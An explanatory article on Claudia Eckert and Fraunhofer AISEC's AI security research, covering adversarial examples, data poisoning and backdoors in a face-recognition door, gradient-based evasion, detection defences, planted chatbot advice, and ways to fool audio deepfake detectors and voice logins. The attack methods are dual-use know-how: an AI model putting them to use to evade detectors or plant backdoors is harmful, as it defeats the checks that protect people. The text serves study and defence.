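# Claudia Eckert and AI Security Research at Fraunhofer AISEC

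## The institute, its leadership and the meaning of AI security

The Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC) is a German cybersecurity research institute in Garching, near Munich. The computer scientist Claudia Eckert founded it in 2009 and led it until the end of September 2026. Its staff design and test secure chips, operating systems, networks and cloud services for companies and public authorities. Its artificial intelligence department studies how attackers can make machine learning models fail, how to harden the models, and how to recognize machine-faked voices. Since July 2025 Eckert has also been president of acatech, the German National Academy of Science and Engineering, and in that role she argues publicly about AI, cybersecurity and Germany's dependence on foreign technology.

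### A research institute that lives partly on contracts

AISEC belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a nonprofit organization founded in 1949 for applied research, meaning work intended for a user, often a paying one. According to Fraunhofer AISEC, its parent has nearly 32,000 employees in 75 institutes and research units, with an annual budget of €3.6 billion. Of that, €3.1 billion counts as contract research, a category that includes public funding as well as payments from companies. Companies paid €867 million in 2024, about a quarter of the whole budget. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's newsletter *Innovating with Security* (2025), industry contracts and publicly financed projects bring in around 70 percent of contract research revenue. Base funding from the federal and state governments makes up most of the rest.

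Under this model, a Fraunhofer director has to win projects as well as supervise research, and the institute's work depends partly on what firms and ministries will pay for.

AISEC began as a project group of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology (SIT) in Darmstadt. Eckert was head of SIT when she moved to Munich in 2008, and she set up the group there a year later. It became a Fraunhofer research institution in its own right on 1 July 2011 and an independent institute in December 2013. It opened a site in Berlin in 2014 and another in Weiden, in the Upper Palatinate, in 2017. In autumn 2019 the Munich staff moved to the Garching research campus, where the Technical University of Munich (TUM) has its computer science departments. The institute's website gives a headcount of about 260. In a flyer of June 2026, Fraunhofer AISEC (2026) gave a headcount of 230 and listed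 ties to TUM, the Freie Universität Berlin and the technical university in Amberg-Weiden.

AI security is a modest part of the institute's work. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Press Releases* (2026) lists eight items dated from 9 June to 22 October 2026. One announces the change of leadership. Three concern security chips, including a German-made one with post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers). The others deal with an operating system kernel, a European cloud infrastructure, data exchange in the semiconductor industry, and health data. Only the health project, ANONY-MED 2, is mainly about AI. In it, the institute is working with the Berlin hospital Charité and a software company to develop ways to anonymize patient data and the models that hospitals train on that data.

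Press releases are a crude measure because they follow project starts and product launches, so a group that mostly publishes papers will hardly appear in them. But the proportion is similar in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Annual Report 2025*, where secure generative AI is one of eight research highlights. Eckert and her co-director Georg Sigl ranked AI higher in the 2025 newsletter, as one of three core competencies with quantum technologies and microelectronics. However, they were matching the institute's strengths to the key technologies in the federal government's High-Tech Agenda, so a count of projects is probably a better guide to how staff spend their time.

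### Eckert's career and the change of October 2026

Eckert came to AI from systems security. Her 1993 doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) was about building secure distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network. She held a chair for IT security in Darmstadt from 2001 and then in Munich. TUM's *Chair of IT Security* describes research there on trustworthy embedded platforms, security protocols and the detection of malware with machine learning.

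That last subject combines the two fields. A traditional virus scanner compares a file with the signatures of known malware, so it misses malware that nobody has catalogued. A learned detector trains on many programs labelled "harmless" or "malicious" and classifies a new program by its features, such as the sequence of requests it makes to the operating system. In 2016 Eckert co-authored a paper on a deep learning classifier of this kind. By then she had also begun to publish on the reverse problem of how an attacker can corrupt a learned model's training data.

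On 1 July 2025, Eckert succeeded Jan Wörner as president of acatech, a German academy that advises policymakers under a mandate from the federal government and the state of Bavaria. Fraunhofer AISEC reported in *acatech Executive Committee elects Claudia Eckert as President of the German Academy* that the vote was unanimous. She had been a member of the academy since 2010 and of its executive board since 2014. The academy has two presidents, one from science and one from industry, and Eckert holds the science post. Her counterpart was at first Thomas Weber. Siegfried Russwurm, a former president of the Federation of German Industries, took over from Weber on 1 April 2026 (acatech, 2026).

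When Eckert became president of acatech, she also became co-chair, with the federal research minister, of the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of around 200 AI experts from business, science and society. She had belonged to the network's working group on IT security, privacy and law since 2017.

For a time she held all of these jobs at once. An interviewer in the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Das ganze Innovations-Ökosystem braucht einen Ruck* (2026) asked how she fit the academy, the institute and the university chair into a working day.

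The handover took effect on 1 October 2026, and the institute announced it on 22 October. Franziska Boenisch became a director of AISEC and, at the same time, took the Chair of Software and Systems Security at TUM. Sigl, a TUM professor and a director since 2010, became managing director. The institute had two directors before the change and has two now. Eckert signed Fraunhofer AISEC's 2024 annual report (*Jahresbericht 2024*) as managing director and Sigl signed it as director, so Boenisch succeeded Eckert in the professorship and the directorship that goes with it, but not as managing director.

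The Technical University of Munich had begun its search more than a year earlier. Its advertisement, *Full Professor in »Software & System Security«* (August 2025), combined the chair and the directorship in one position. It listed "Secure AI and AI for security" as one of seven possible areas of focus, alongside subjects such as embedded systems, risk analysis and privacy technology.

Boenisch's research combines AI and privacy. According to CISPA, the Helmholtz center for information security in Saarland, she was a doctoral researcher in AISEC's department for secure systems engineering from 2019 to 2022 and took her doctorate at the Freie Universität Berlin. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Vector Institute in Toronto. From September 2023 she was on the faculty at CISPA, where she and Adam Dziedzic led a laboratory for secure, private and trustworthy machine learning. When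 she won a Werner-von-Siemens Fellowship, CISPA (2025) highlighted her research on individualized privacy, which starts from the observation that people need different levels of protection. She is a machine learning specialist in a directorship that a systems security researcher had held from the start. Two months into her tenure, it is too early to tell whether the institute's mix of projects will change under her.

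Eckert no longer runs AISEC, but acatech's *Executive Board* page lists her as a member of its board of trustees and as an Emerita of Excellence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *Claudia Eckert*, a profile from the science forum Falling Walls, also says her directorship ended in September 2026, but still describes her as a professor at the university. The chair's *Location* page on TUM's site supports acatech's newer account, since it carries the chair's new name, Software and System Security, and a notice of 3 November 2026 welcoming Boenisch.

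Eckert also sits on the Bavarian AI Council and on the supervisory board of the Bundesdruckerei Group, the federal company that produces Germany's passports. Bundesdruckerei leads MÖVE, a project that compares AI models for use in public administration, with AISEC as a partner. These connections give her a practitioner's knowledge of the field. Organizations close to her can also gain when the state spends more on cybersecurity, which is relevant when she recommends such spending.

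### Three meanings of AI security

People use "AI security" to refer to attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out with AI, and the use of AI for defence. AISEC works on all three, often in the same project.

An attack on an AI system targets the model. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Cognitive Security Technologies* page gives the example of a door that opens by face recognition. An attacker presents an adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong, and the door opens to an unauthorized person. The attack exploits a weakness in what the model learned, so it can work even if the lock and the network have no faults.

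In an attack carried out with AI, the model is the attacker's tool and the target can be anything. AISEC joined the seL4 Foundation in September 2026 because, it said, agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, makes it easier to find and exploit vulnerabilities in software. The institute is studying seL4 as a remedy. seL4 is a microkernel, the small innermost core of an operating system, and contains no AI. It is formally verified, which means that its developers have a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Such a proof rules out whole classes of programming error in the verified code, so no search will find them there, but it does not cover the applications that run on top.

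AI used for defence protects some other system. Examples include Eckert's malware detectors and anomaly detection, in which a model learns the normal traffic of a network or the normal readings of a machine and raises an alarm when something departs from them. Installing such a system also gives attackers a new target. High accuracy on ordinary malware is no evidence that a detector will hold up against malware written to evade it.

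A single faked phone call can involve AI as a tool of attack, a tool of defence and a target. A fraudster uses AI to clone a manager's voice, and the company screens its calls with an AI detector. If the fraudster plays the fake through a loudspeaker and re-records it to get past the detector, that is also an attack on an AI system.

AI security deals with harm that requires an adversary, while AI safety deals with a model's own harmful behaviour. German uses the same word, *Sicherheit*, for both. If a chatbot advises a patient to stop taking a necessary medicine, that is a safety failure if nobody has tampered with the chatbot, but a security failure if somebody planted the advice in a web page it read.

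Some of the institute's work falls between AI security and AI safety. In 2026 four members of its AI department published a method for steering language models toward secure program code. It addresses faults that a model introduces into a program without being attacked, and that an attacker may exploit later. Most of AISEC's AI research, though, concerns security. No title on the department's publication list concerns models that deceive their operators or pursue their own aims, a central worry in AI safety research.

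### Threat models

Any claim that a system is secure depends on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The door with face recognition shows how much can turn on it. Here are three people who might try to get in:

| Attacker | Wants | Knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger at the door | To enter as any employee | Only whether the door opens | Their own appearance |
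| Someone with a copy of the model | To enter as one particular employee | The model's internal parameters | Their own appearance, after computing a disguise |
| A supplier of training photos | To enter months later | Part of the training data | Some of the photos and their labels |

The stranger has to guess, so a limit on failed attempts may be enough to stop them. The limit does little against the person with a copy of the model, who can try thousands of disguises on a computer at home and come to the door once. It also can't stop the supplier, whose attack is over before anyone installs the camera. If a company tests its door only against strangers and tells customers that the system is "robust", its test supports that claim only for the first row of the table.

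The attacker in a threat model can also be unrealistically strong. An attacker who can edit every pixel of the camera image is easy to study in a laboratory, but a real intruder has to cope with distance, lighting and the angle of the camera. A defence that fails against the laboratory attacker might still work against the intruder, so the assumptions behind a result matter as much as the error rate.

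### The department for Cognitive Security Technologies

Most of the institute's AI research comes from the Cognitive Security Technologies department, which works on AI methods for IT security and on the security of AI methods themselves. It sells services in both areas. Customers can have its staff evaluate face recognition cameras or systems that identify a speaker by voice. The staff also check training data for labelling mistakes and for data poisoning, where an attacker changes the data so that the model learns something wrong.

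One of the department's main projects is a test procedure that gives a model's owner key figures for its vulnerability. The department compares this to a penetration test, in which a company hires specialists to break into its own network. It also offers to harden the model afterwards. Like a penetration test, the procedure can prove that a weakness exists, but a clean result shows only that the testers did not find one with the time and access they had.

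Three researchers recur in the department's publications. Konstantin Böttinger started in conventional software security. In 2015 and 2016 he wrote with Eckert on encrypted web traffic and on fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of unusual inputs until it crashes. He later co-wrote much of the department's work on adversarial examples and, with Philip Sperl and two others, the 2026 paper on secure program code. Sperl has worked mainly on detecting attacks and anomalies from the activity inside a neural network. In 2025 the institute named him as its contact for DSgenAI, a project of three Bavarian Fraunhofer institutes on generative AI for signal processing. Nicolas Müller published on data poisoning in 2020. Since 2021 most of his papers have been about faked speech, including a 2025 study of replay attacks that he wrote with Sperl.

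## Attacks on machine learning models and secure deployment

An attacker can target a machine learning model at several points. In an evasion attack, they change the input to a trained model. In data poisoning, they change the training data. In a privacy attack, they query the model or observe what it sends out during training to infer something about its training data, without changing anything.

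The door with face recognition is vulnerable to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Wearing a disguise in front of the camera is evasion, as is re-recording a voice clip to get it past a deepfake detector. In a poisoning attack, a supplier could add photos of many different people in the same striped glasses to the training data, all labeled with the managing director's name. A model trained on them may open the door to anyone in striped glasses. It still recognizes everybody else correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test will miss this backdoor. In a privacy attack called membership inference, someone submits a photo and reads the model's confidence score. Unusually high confidence suggests that the photo was in the training set, which is a serious leak if the set consisted of photos of psychiatric patients, for example. Stronger privacy attacks reconstruct whole training records.

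Eckert's early work on poisoning includes two 2015 papers on the publication list of Fraunhofer AISEC's AI department. One is about classifiers trained on labels that an attacker has corrupted, and the other is about whether poisoned data can mislead feature selection.

*Security of AI-Systems*, published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), is a guide to attacks on machine learning models and the defences against them. Ten people wrote its best-practice chapter: three from AISEC (Böttinger, Sperl and Jan-Philipp Schulze), three from its sister institute Fraunhofer IAIS, three from the testing company TÜViT and one from the BSI. The guide dates from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and concentrates on image recognition, so it is now mainly useful as a record of what the field knew then.

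### How a small change flips a decision

An evasion attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model as wrong as possible, within a limit on its size:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label and f is the model. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. ε limits how much any single feature, such as the brightness of one pixel, may change.

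A linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 1) accepts an input if the weighted sum is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the classifier accepts it. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.2 lowers the first and third features by that amount and raises the second, because its weight is negative. The new input (0.3, 0.6, −0.1) scores 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the classifier rejects it.

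The score fell by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.8. In general, it falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so each additional feature lets the attacker lower it further. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features. If the weights average 1 in absolute value and the image again scores 0.7, changing each pixel by 0.001 lowers the score by 0.784, which is enough to make it negative. The score of an ordinary image doesn't grow in the same way, because some pixels raise it and others lower it, and these effects largely cancel out, whereas the attacker changes every pixel in the direction that lowers the score.

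Neural networks often behave almost linearly over short distances. So the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, changes the input slightly in that direction, and repeats. After each step, the attacker trims any change that exceeds the limit ε. This method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a standard test of adversarial robustness. It requires the model's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works best when the substitute resembles the target.

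### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. During training, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the model and adds the altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. The BSI guide recommends this for every model that takes input from outside.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training. A model trained against tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone sticks a bright patch on the object. If the developer sets ε too high, some altered inputs actually resemble another class, and the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs suffers. Training is also slower because each example needs several extra computations to generate the attack.

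A certificate is stronger because it proves that no change within a given limit can flip the decision. For the linear classifier above, the score is 0.7 and the absolute weights sum to 4, so no change smaller than 0.7 / 4 = 0.175 per feature can flip the decision.

To answer the same question for a deep network, the verifier must account for every way the neurons might switch on or off, and the computation required can grow very quickly. According to the BSI guide, exact verification was feasible in 2022 for networks of up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers. Special training could raise the number of neurons tenfold. Approximate methods reached about 100,000 neurons and ten layers, with looser bounds. Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and applies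 to the smoothed model, which may be less accurate than the original. All of these certificates also depend on the threat model, so a proof about small pixel changes does not cover a rotated photo.

### Detecting altered inputs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and try to detect altered inputs as they arrive. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) tested whether such inputs leave a recognizable trace inside the network. They attacked image classifiers with five methods and recorded the activations (the neurons' output values) in the dense layers, where each neuron connects to all neurons of the layer before. They trained a second network, the alarm model, to tell the activations of altered images from those of clean ones.

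On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the alarm models reached F1 scores between 0.975 and 0.993 against the attacks they had trained on. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photos of animals and vehicles, the scores were between 0.727 and 0.855. These scores are weaker than they look because the test sets held about as many altered images as clean ones, so a detector that always raises the alarm would score 0.67.

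On CIFAR-10, the alarm models also flagged 22 percent of clean images on average and missed 16 percent of altered ones. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the system would raise about 220 false alarms for each attack, and a person would have to check them all.

Sperl and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the alarm model and optimized against it. These attacks still succeeded in 99 percent of cases on MNIST and 84.1 percent on CIFAR-10, but they required more distortion. The attacker had to distort the MNIST images 62 percent more than without the alarm model, and the average distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.14 to 5.06. That could matter to an attacker who has to stay inconspicuous. But the abstract's statement that attackers cannot easily bypass the method is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 84 percent.

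Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The defences' developers had already tried to test them against informed attackers, but their tests were too weak. DLA was not among the thirteen, so the paper does not directly refute it, but it does show that a developer's own failure to break a defence is poor evidence that the defence is secure. Two years later, in their chapter of the BSI guide, Sperl and Böttinger described detection as a second line of defence and warned that attackers with full knowledge "will be successful eventually".

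Reading activations has a more promising use in anomaly detection. In *A³* (2020), Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger gave a detector 100 known anomalies to learn from. In one experiment it reached an average precision of 0.98, against 0.96 for the best competing method. The weakness against informed attackers matters less for faults such as a worn bearing, which don't adapt to the detector.

### Quantum models under attack

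A quantum machine learning model does part of its computation in a quantum circuit, whose adjustable gates act as weights. In *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, West and colleagues (2022) found that attacks designed for classical networks hardly affected quantum ones. They suggested that quantum models learn different and more meaningful features.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024) tested both kinds of model at AISEC on images simple enough to show what an attack changed. They generated 1,000 training and 200 test images of 16 × 16 pixels, each showing one of four shapes made of bars, such as a minus or a plus sign. To turn a minus into a plus, an attack should add a vertical bar. Changes scattered elsewhere suggest that the model relies on meaningless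 features.

They compared two quantum models with two classical ones. One quantum model used re-upload encoding, which feeds the pixels into the circuit repeatedly as rotation angles. The other used amplitude encoding, which stores the whole image in the circuit's initial state. Amplitude encoding is not yet practical for large inputs on real hardware. The classical models were a small convolutional network and a "Fourier network", a sum of sine and cosine waves that is mathematically similar to the re-upload model.

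All four models classified clean images almost perfectly but lost much of their accuracy under PGD. Attacks computed on the Fourier network also transferred to the re-upload model and cut its accuracy by about half. Only the amplitude model resisted transfer attacks. It was still vulnerable to direct attacks, so it probably had different weaknesses rather than fewer. The attacks on it were also the most scattered, whereas one would expect the opposite from a model with more meaningful features.

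The researchers then trained the re-upload model with a penalty on large encoding weights, a form of regularization. They measured the effect with a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Lower is better:

| Model | L after 20 training rounds | L after 100 training rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload, no penalty | 73.11 | 106.33 |
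| Re-upload, penalty 0.1 | 18.18 | 19.77 |
| Re-upload, penalty 0.2 | 13.50 | 11.83 |
| Fourier network | 25.38 | not given |
| Convolutional network | 20.24 | not given |

The penalty lowered the bound to the level of the classical networks and made the quantum model more robust against transfer attacks. Without the penalty, longer training made the model more vulnerable. The bounds are useful for comparing models, but even the lowest one guarantees nothing at the attack strengths in the study. Changing all 256 pixels by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.6, so the lowest bound, 11.83, allows the output to change by about 19 (11.83 × 1.6), while the outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1.

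The wider literature doesn't support a general quantum advantage either. Dowling, West and Southwell (2024) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers* that quantum classifiers have some protection in particular cases, such as against weak changes to data that resembles the training data. *SoK* (2025), a review with its own experiments, reports that quantum models withstood flipped training labels better than classical ones but were substantially more vulnerable to gradient-based evasion.

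Researchers also disagree about the remedy. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *Quantum and Classical AI Security*, Wendlinger and Tscharke recommend both adversarial training and regularization for quantum models. West and colleagues had found that adversarial training added little to the robustness of quantum networks against classical attacks. The AISEC experiment tested only regularization, so it can't resolve the disagreement.

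### Language models and agents

AISEC has published little on language models. The department lists ten papers for 2025 and 2026. Going by their titles, six concern quantum computing, two faked voices, one private learning and one language models. None concerns AI agents. The institute has joined the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry initiative on safe development and deployment.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to steer a language model toward writing secure code. The researchers started with pairs of code snippets that do the same job, one secure and one vulnerable. They recorded a model's internal activations for both and subtracted the average for vulnerable code from the average for secure code. The resulting vector points roughly toward "more secure" in the model's activations. The method adds this vector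 at one of the middle layers while the model writes new code. Fifty pairs were enough, and the model needs no retraining.

The team tried this on six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters and a benchmark of 91 programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of outputs that both worked and passed two automatic security scanners:

| Model | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
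| Llama 2 | 33.0 | 34.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral | 44.2 | 48.7 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8 | 60.3 | 47.3 |
| Code Llama | 42.1 | 48.2 | 42.9 |
| StarCoder2 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 42.2 |

Adding the vector improved every model's results by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points, though the gain for StarCoder2 is within the margin of error. Subtracting it should have made the code worse but didn't for Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, so the vector doesn't capture only security. An older method, which forces or forbids certain keywords as the model generates code, did better than the vector when used alone with Llama 3.1 (59.2 percent) and DeepSeek (62.4 percent). Combining the two methods worked best, but more than a third of the outputs still failed.

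Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often "aware" of a vulnerability while they write it. Their data support only the narrower claim that the activations contain information that separates secure from insecure code. They expect the method to work on larger models but did not test any. An attacker who can tamper with a running model could also subtract the vector to make some models write more vulnerable code, without changing the training data.

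### Training on patient data

The privacy attacks most directly affect hospitals that want to use AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection. Fraunhofer AISEC argues that anonymizing this data and measuring how well the anonymization works would reduce legal uncertainty for developers.

On 13 August 2026, Fraunhofer AISEC announced ANONY-MED 2, a project funded by the federal research ministry. The partners plan to generate synthetic patient records and to train models in a way that keeps individual patients' data out of the parameters. They intend to demonstrate both methods on stroke therapy and to produce an open toolkit and a handbook for hospitals. An earlier project also worked on synthetic data. The Berlin Institute of Health's *ANONY-MED* page describes its planned toolbox, which is based on generative AI and has uses in radiology, cardiology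 and stroke care.

Synthetic records belong to no real person, but they can still expose one if the generator has memorized a patient's data and reproduces it. According to the BSI guide, training data is easiest to reconstruct from generative models. Older techniques have problems too. In heise online's *Secure handling of medical data*, Esfandiar Mohammadi, who heads a separate project called AnoMed, says that "the classic anonymization procedures have not worked".

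Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what can leak. It requires random noise in the computation, enough that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's record. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results of the computation K:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

This ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the ε of evasion attacks. At ε = 0.1, one patient's record can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely. At ε = 5, it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, which is very weak protection, so a claim of "differential privacy" means little without the value of ε. The BSI guide also mistakenly lists k-anonymity as a form of differential privacy. K-anonymity makes each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 others, but it doesn't limit how much one record can change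 the likelihood of a result.

Differential privacy protects individual records, but it doesn't hide facts about whole groups or stop anyone from copying the model. The noise it adds also reduces accuracy most where examples are scarce, so a stroke model could perform worse on rare kinds of stroke.

Several hospitals can also train a model together through federated learning. Each hospital keeps its raw patient records on site, trains a shared model on them, and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends the improved model back.

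The changes can still reveal patient data to whoever receives them, so federated learning often needs differential privacy or encryption as well. Federated learning also makes poisoning harder to spot, because nobody can inspect all the training data. Suppose three hospitals propose changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 9 to one parameter, and the last is malicious. The average is 3.1, far from what the two honest hospitals proposed. The median is 0.2, so a server that uses medians would ignore the attacker. This defense fails once attackers control most of the participants.

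In 2025, Fraunhofer AISEC announced a project on forensic analysis of AI systems to a standard that courts would accept. After a wrong diagnosis, for example, an investigator might have to establish whether the cause was an altered scan, a poisoned training set or an ordinary error. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains its trigger, so the investigator would need the exact model version, the input and ideally the training data, with proof that nobody had changed them since.

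Published results from ANONY-MED 2 and the forensics project are harder to find than announcements. No title on the department's publication list mentions medical data or forensics, although partners and other departments may have published elsewhere. The closest entry is a 2025 paper on differentially private learning from imbalanced data, where some classes have few examples. Boenisch, the institute's new director, is one of its four authors.

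## Detecting audio deepfakes

AISEC has documented its work on audio deepfakes much better than its work on medical data. Its researchers have published several of their datasets along with their results, so outsiders can check both. An audio deepfake is speech that a machine has generated or altered to sound like a real person. Text-to-speech systems generate it from written text, and voice conversion systems change the voice in an existing recording.

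Some banks, insurers and phone companies let callers identify themselves by voice. Fraunhofer AISEC's undated web page *Deepfakes* describes a penetration test of one such login at a major German insurance company. The team cloned a customer's voice from a ten-minute recording of a public speech and used it to get into that person's account. The institute doesn't say how many attempts this took, so the test shows that the login could be fooled but not how easily. One possible defence is to put a deepfake detector in front of the login.

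### How a detector works

Most detectors have a front end, which turns the sound into features, and a back end, a classifier that turns the features into a score. Many older front ends compute a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Others work directly on the waveform, typically 16,000 numbers per second. Newer front ends use a large network such as Wav2Vec 2.0, which has already learned patterns in speech from unlabelled recordings. The back end learns from recordings labelled "genuine" or "fake".

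Somebody then has to set a threshold above which a score counts as "fake". These made-up figures show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Genuine recordings rejected | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 14% |

At a threshold of 0.5, both error rates are 5 percent, which is this detector's equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better, and guessing gives 50 percent. Researchers can use the EER to compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold, but they need the correct labels to calculate it. A bank screening live calls doesn't have these labels and must choose its threshold in advance.

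### From the laboratory to the internet

For years, most researchers trained and tested their detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a dataset from a public competition whose genuine speech comes from studio recordings. To see how well such detectors work on other data, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, rebuilt twelve architectures, trained them on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on a new collection, In-the-Wild. It contains 37.9 hours of existing recordings of 58 politicians and celebrities, of which 17.2 hours are fake. The fakes came from clips openly presented as deepfakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. For comparison, the team looked for genuine recordings of the same people with similar background noise and emotion.

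RawGAT-ST, the best architecture on ASVspoof, had an EER of 1.2 percent there but 37.2 percent on the found recordings. RawNet2 had the lowest EER on those recordings, at 33.9 percent. Many detectors did no better than guessing. One configuration had an EER of 91 percent, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings.

A detector can do worse than guessing if it relies on a shortcut, a clue that happens to match the labels in the training data but has little to do with whether the audio is fake. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, had already found one in ASVspoof 2019. Its genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end, because speech generators usually produce none. A small network given only the length of each recording's opening silence reached an EER of 15.1 percent. When the researchers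 trimmed the silences, RawNet2's EER rose from 3.6 to 15.5 percent.

This finding also casts doubt on the 2022 study's advice to use whole recordings. In that study, detectors given whole recordings had about half the EER on ASVspoof of those given four seconds (9.9 against 18.9 percent). But whole recordings always include the silences, so part of the advantage may come from the shortcut.

### A larger dataset and better detectors

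AISEC's main response to shortcuts is a more varied dataset. Fraunhofer AISEC's *How to build suitable datasets for successful detection of audio deepfakes* explains that a detector trained on a few speech systems learns only the characteristics of those systems. In *MLAAD*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024) started with a collection of genuine audiobooks, speeches and interviews in eight languages. They had speech systems read out the same texts, translated where necessary, so that the choice of words would not give the fakes away. When they trained detectors, they also added noise, music and compression at random to keep the detectors from associating a file format with one label.

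The first version, from January 2024, had 21 speech systems and 22 languages. Version 11, released on 1 September 2026, has 205 systems, 54 languages and 1,153.6 hours of fake speech.

Müller and colleagues trained three detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on up to eight. Training on MLAAD and training on ASVspoof 2019 each produced the best result on four of the eight. Only the detectors trained on MLAAD never fell well below 50 percent accuracy, which suggests that its shortcuts do less harm. However, the team used MLAAD's first version and has not repeated the comparison, so these tests don't measure how much the tenfold increase in speech systems has helped. MLAAD could also introduce a new shortcut. Its genuine counterparts cover only eight languages, so a detector trained without other genuine speech may treat any other language as a sign of a fake.

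Detectors have improved greatly since 2022. In *Real-World Audio Deepfake Detection Using SSL-Based Speech Models and Diverse Training Data*, Schäfer and Neu (2025) presented a detector that reached an EER of 0.73 percent on In-the-Wild. It came from Fraunhofer SIT, the Darmstadt institute from which AISEC grew. They tried combinations of six front ends, four back ends and nine training sets, and choosing the best of many results on one test set tends to make a detector look slightly better than it is. That effect is far too small to explain the drop from 33.9 percent in 2022.

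Newer tests are harder. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 28.4 hours of speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven online platforms, which each compress audio differently. One detector's EER rose from 5.1 percent on In-the-Wild to 40.5 percent on the new recordings. The researchers then trained one architecture separately on each of eight datasets, and the best version still had an EER of 27.7 percent. They did not test Schäfer and Neu's detector or train on MLAAD, so either might give better results.

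The test itself may cause some of the difficulty. Li and colleagues labelled some clips as fake because the content was out of character for the speaker, and they had little material in several languages. One detector's EER was 1.4 percent in Hebrew and 80.4 percent in French. This difference probably reflects peculiarities of the clips as well as the languages.

Their results also show that a detector with a low EER can still mislabel many clips. One detector had an EER of 7.3 percent on In-the-Wild but labelled only 56 percent of the clips correctly. It ranked the clips well, but its threshold for calling a clip fake was in the wrong place.

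### Ordinary changes to the sound

Fooling a deepfake detector can take much less effort than calculating an adversarial example. In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) applied 17 ordinary sound changes, such as echo, background music and compression, without access to the detectors' internals. They tested six open detectors and either three or four commercial ones. The paper gives both numbers for the commercial detectors and reports detailed results for three of them.

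Every system had at least one weakness. The three commercial detectors rejected between 75 and 97 percent of genuine ASVspoof recordings whose speed had been changed. Such a result would mislead a newsroom checking a real interview, although an altered recording arguably deserves an alarm. Missed fakes are more useful to a fraudster. One simple filter reduced the share of MLAAD fakes that a commercial detector caught from 94 to 13 percent.

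Müller and colleagues then retrained an open detector on all 17 changes. Its average accuracy under attack rose from 82.0 to 94.9 percent, compared with 99.4 percent on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy on pitch-shifted recordings rose from 55.0 to only 80.2 percent, although its training had included pitch shifts. Training on nine of the changes worked almost as well as training on all 17, so a developer doesn't have to anticipate every change an attacker might make.

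The follow-up *Proteus* (Müller, TB and Ahmed, 2026) came from Resemble AI, a Californian company that sells synthetic voices and deepfake detection. It describes an automated search for combinations of sound changes that fool the company's own detector while keeping the words and the speaker recognizable. All 100 of the most effective combinations made the detector classify genuine speech as fake. The company considers this "the right failure mode for a security detector to have". It is less reassuring for anyone who needs to prove that a recording is real, because an opponent could alter a copy until a detector rejects it.

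Nicolas Müller leads much of AISEC's work on faked voices. According to his CV, he has worked at AISEC since 2017, wrote his doctorate under Eckert, and has been a part-time research consultant to Resemble AI since November 2024. Some of his co-authors, including Piotr Kawa, also list the company as an affiliation. Resemble AI benefits when people believe they need a detector. DeePen does not present detectors favorably, but it withholds the names of the commercial systems because of confidentiality agreements, so readers can't tell whether Resemble AI's product was among them.

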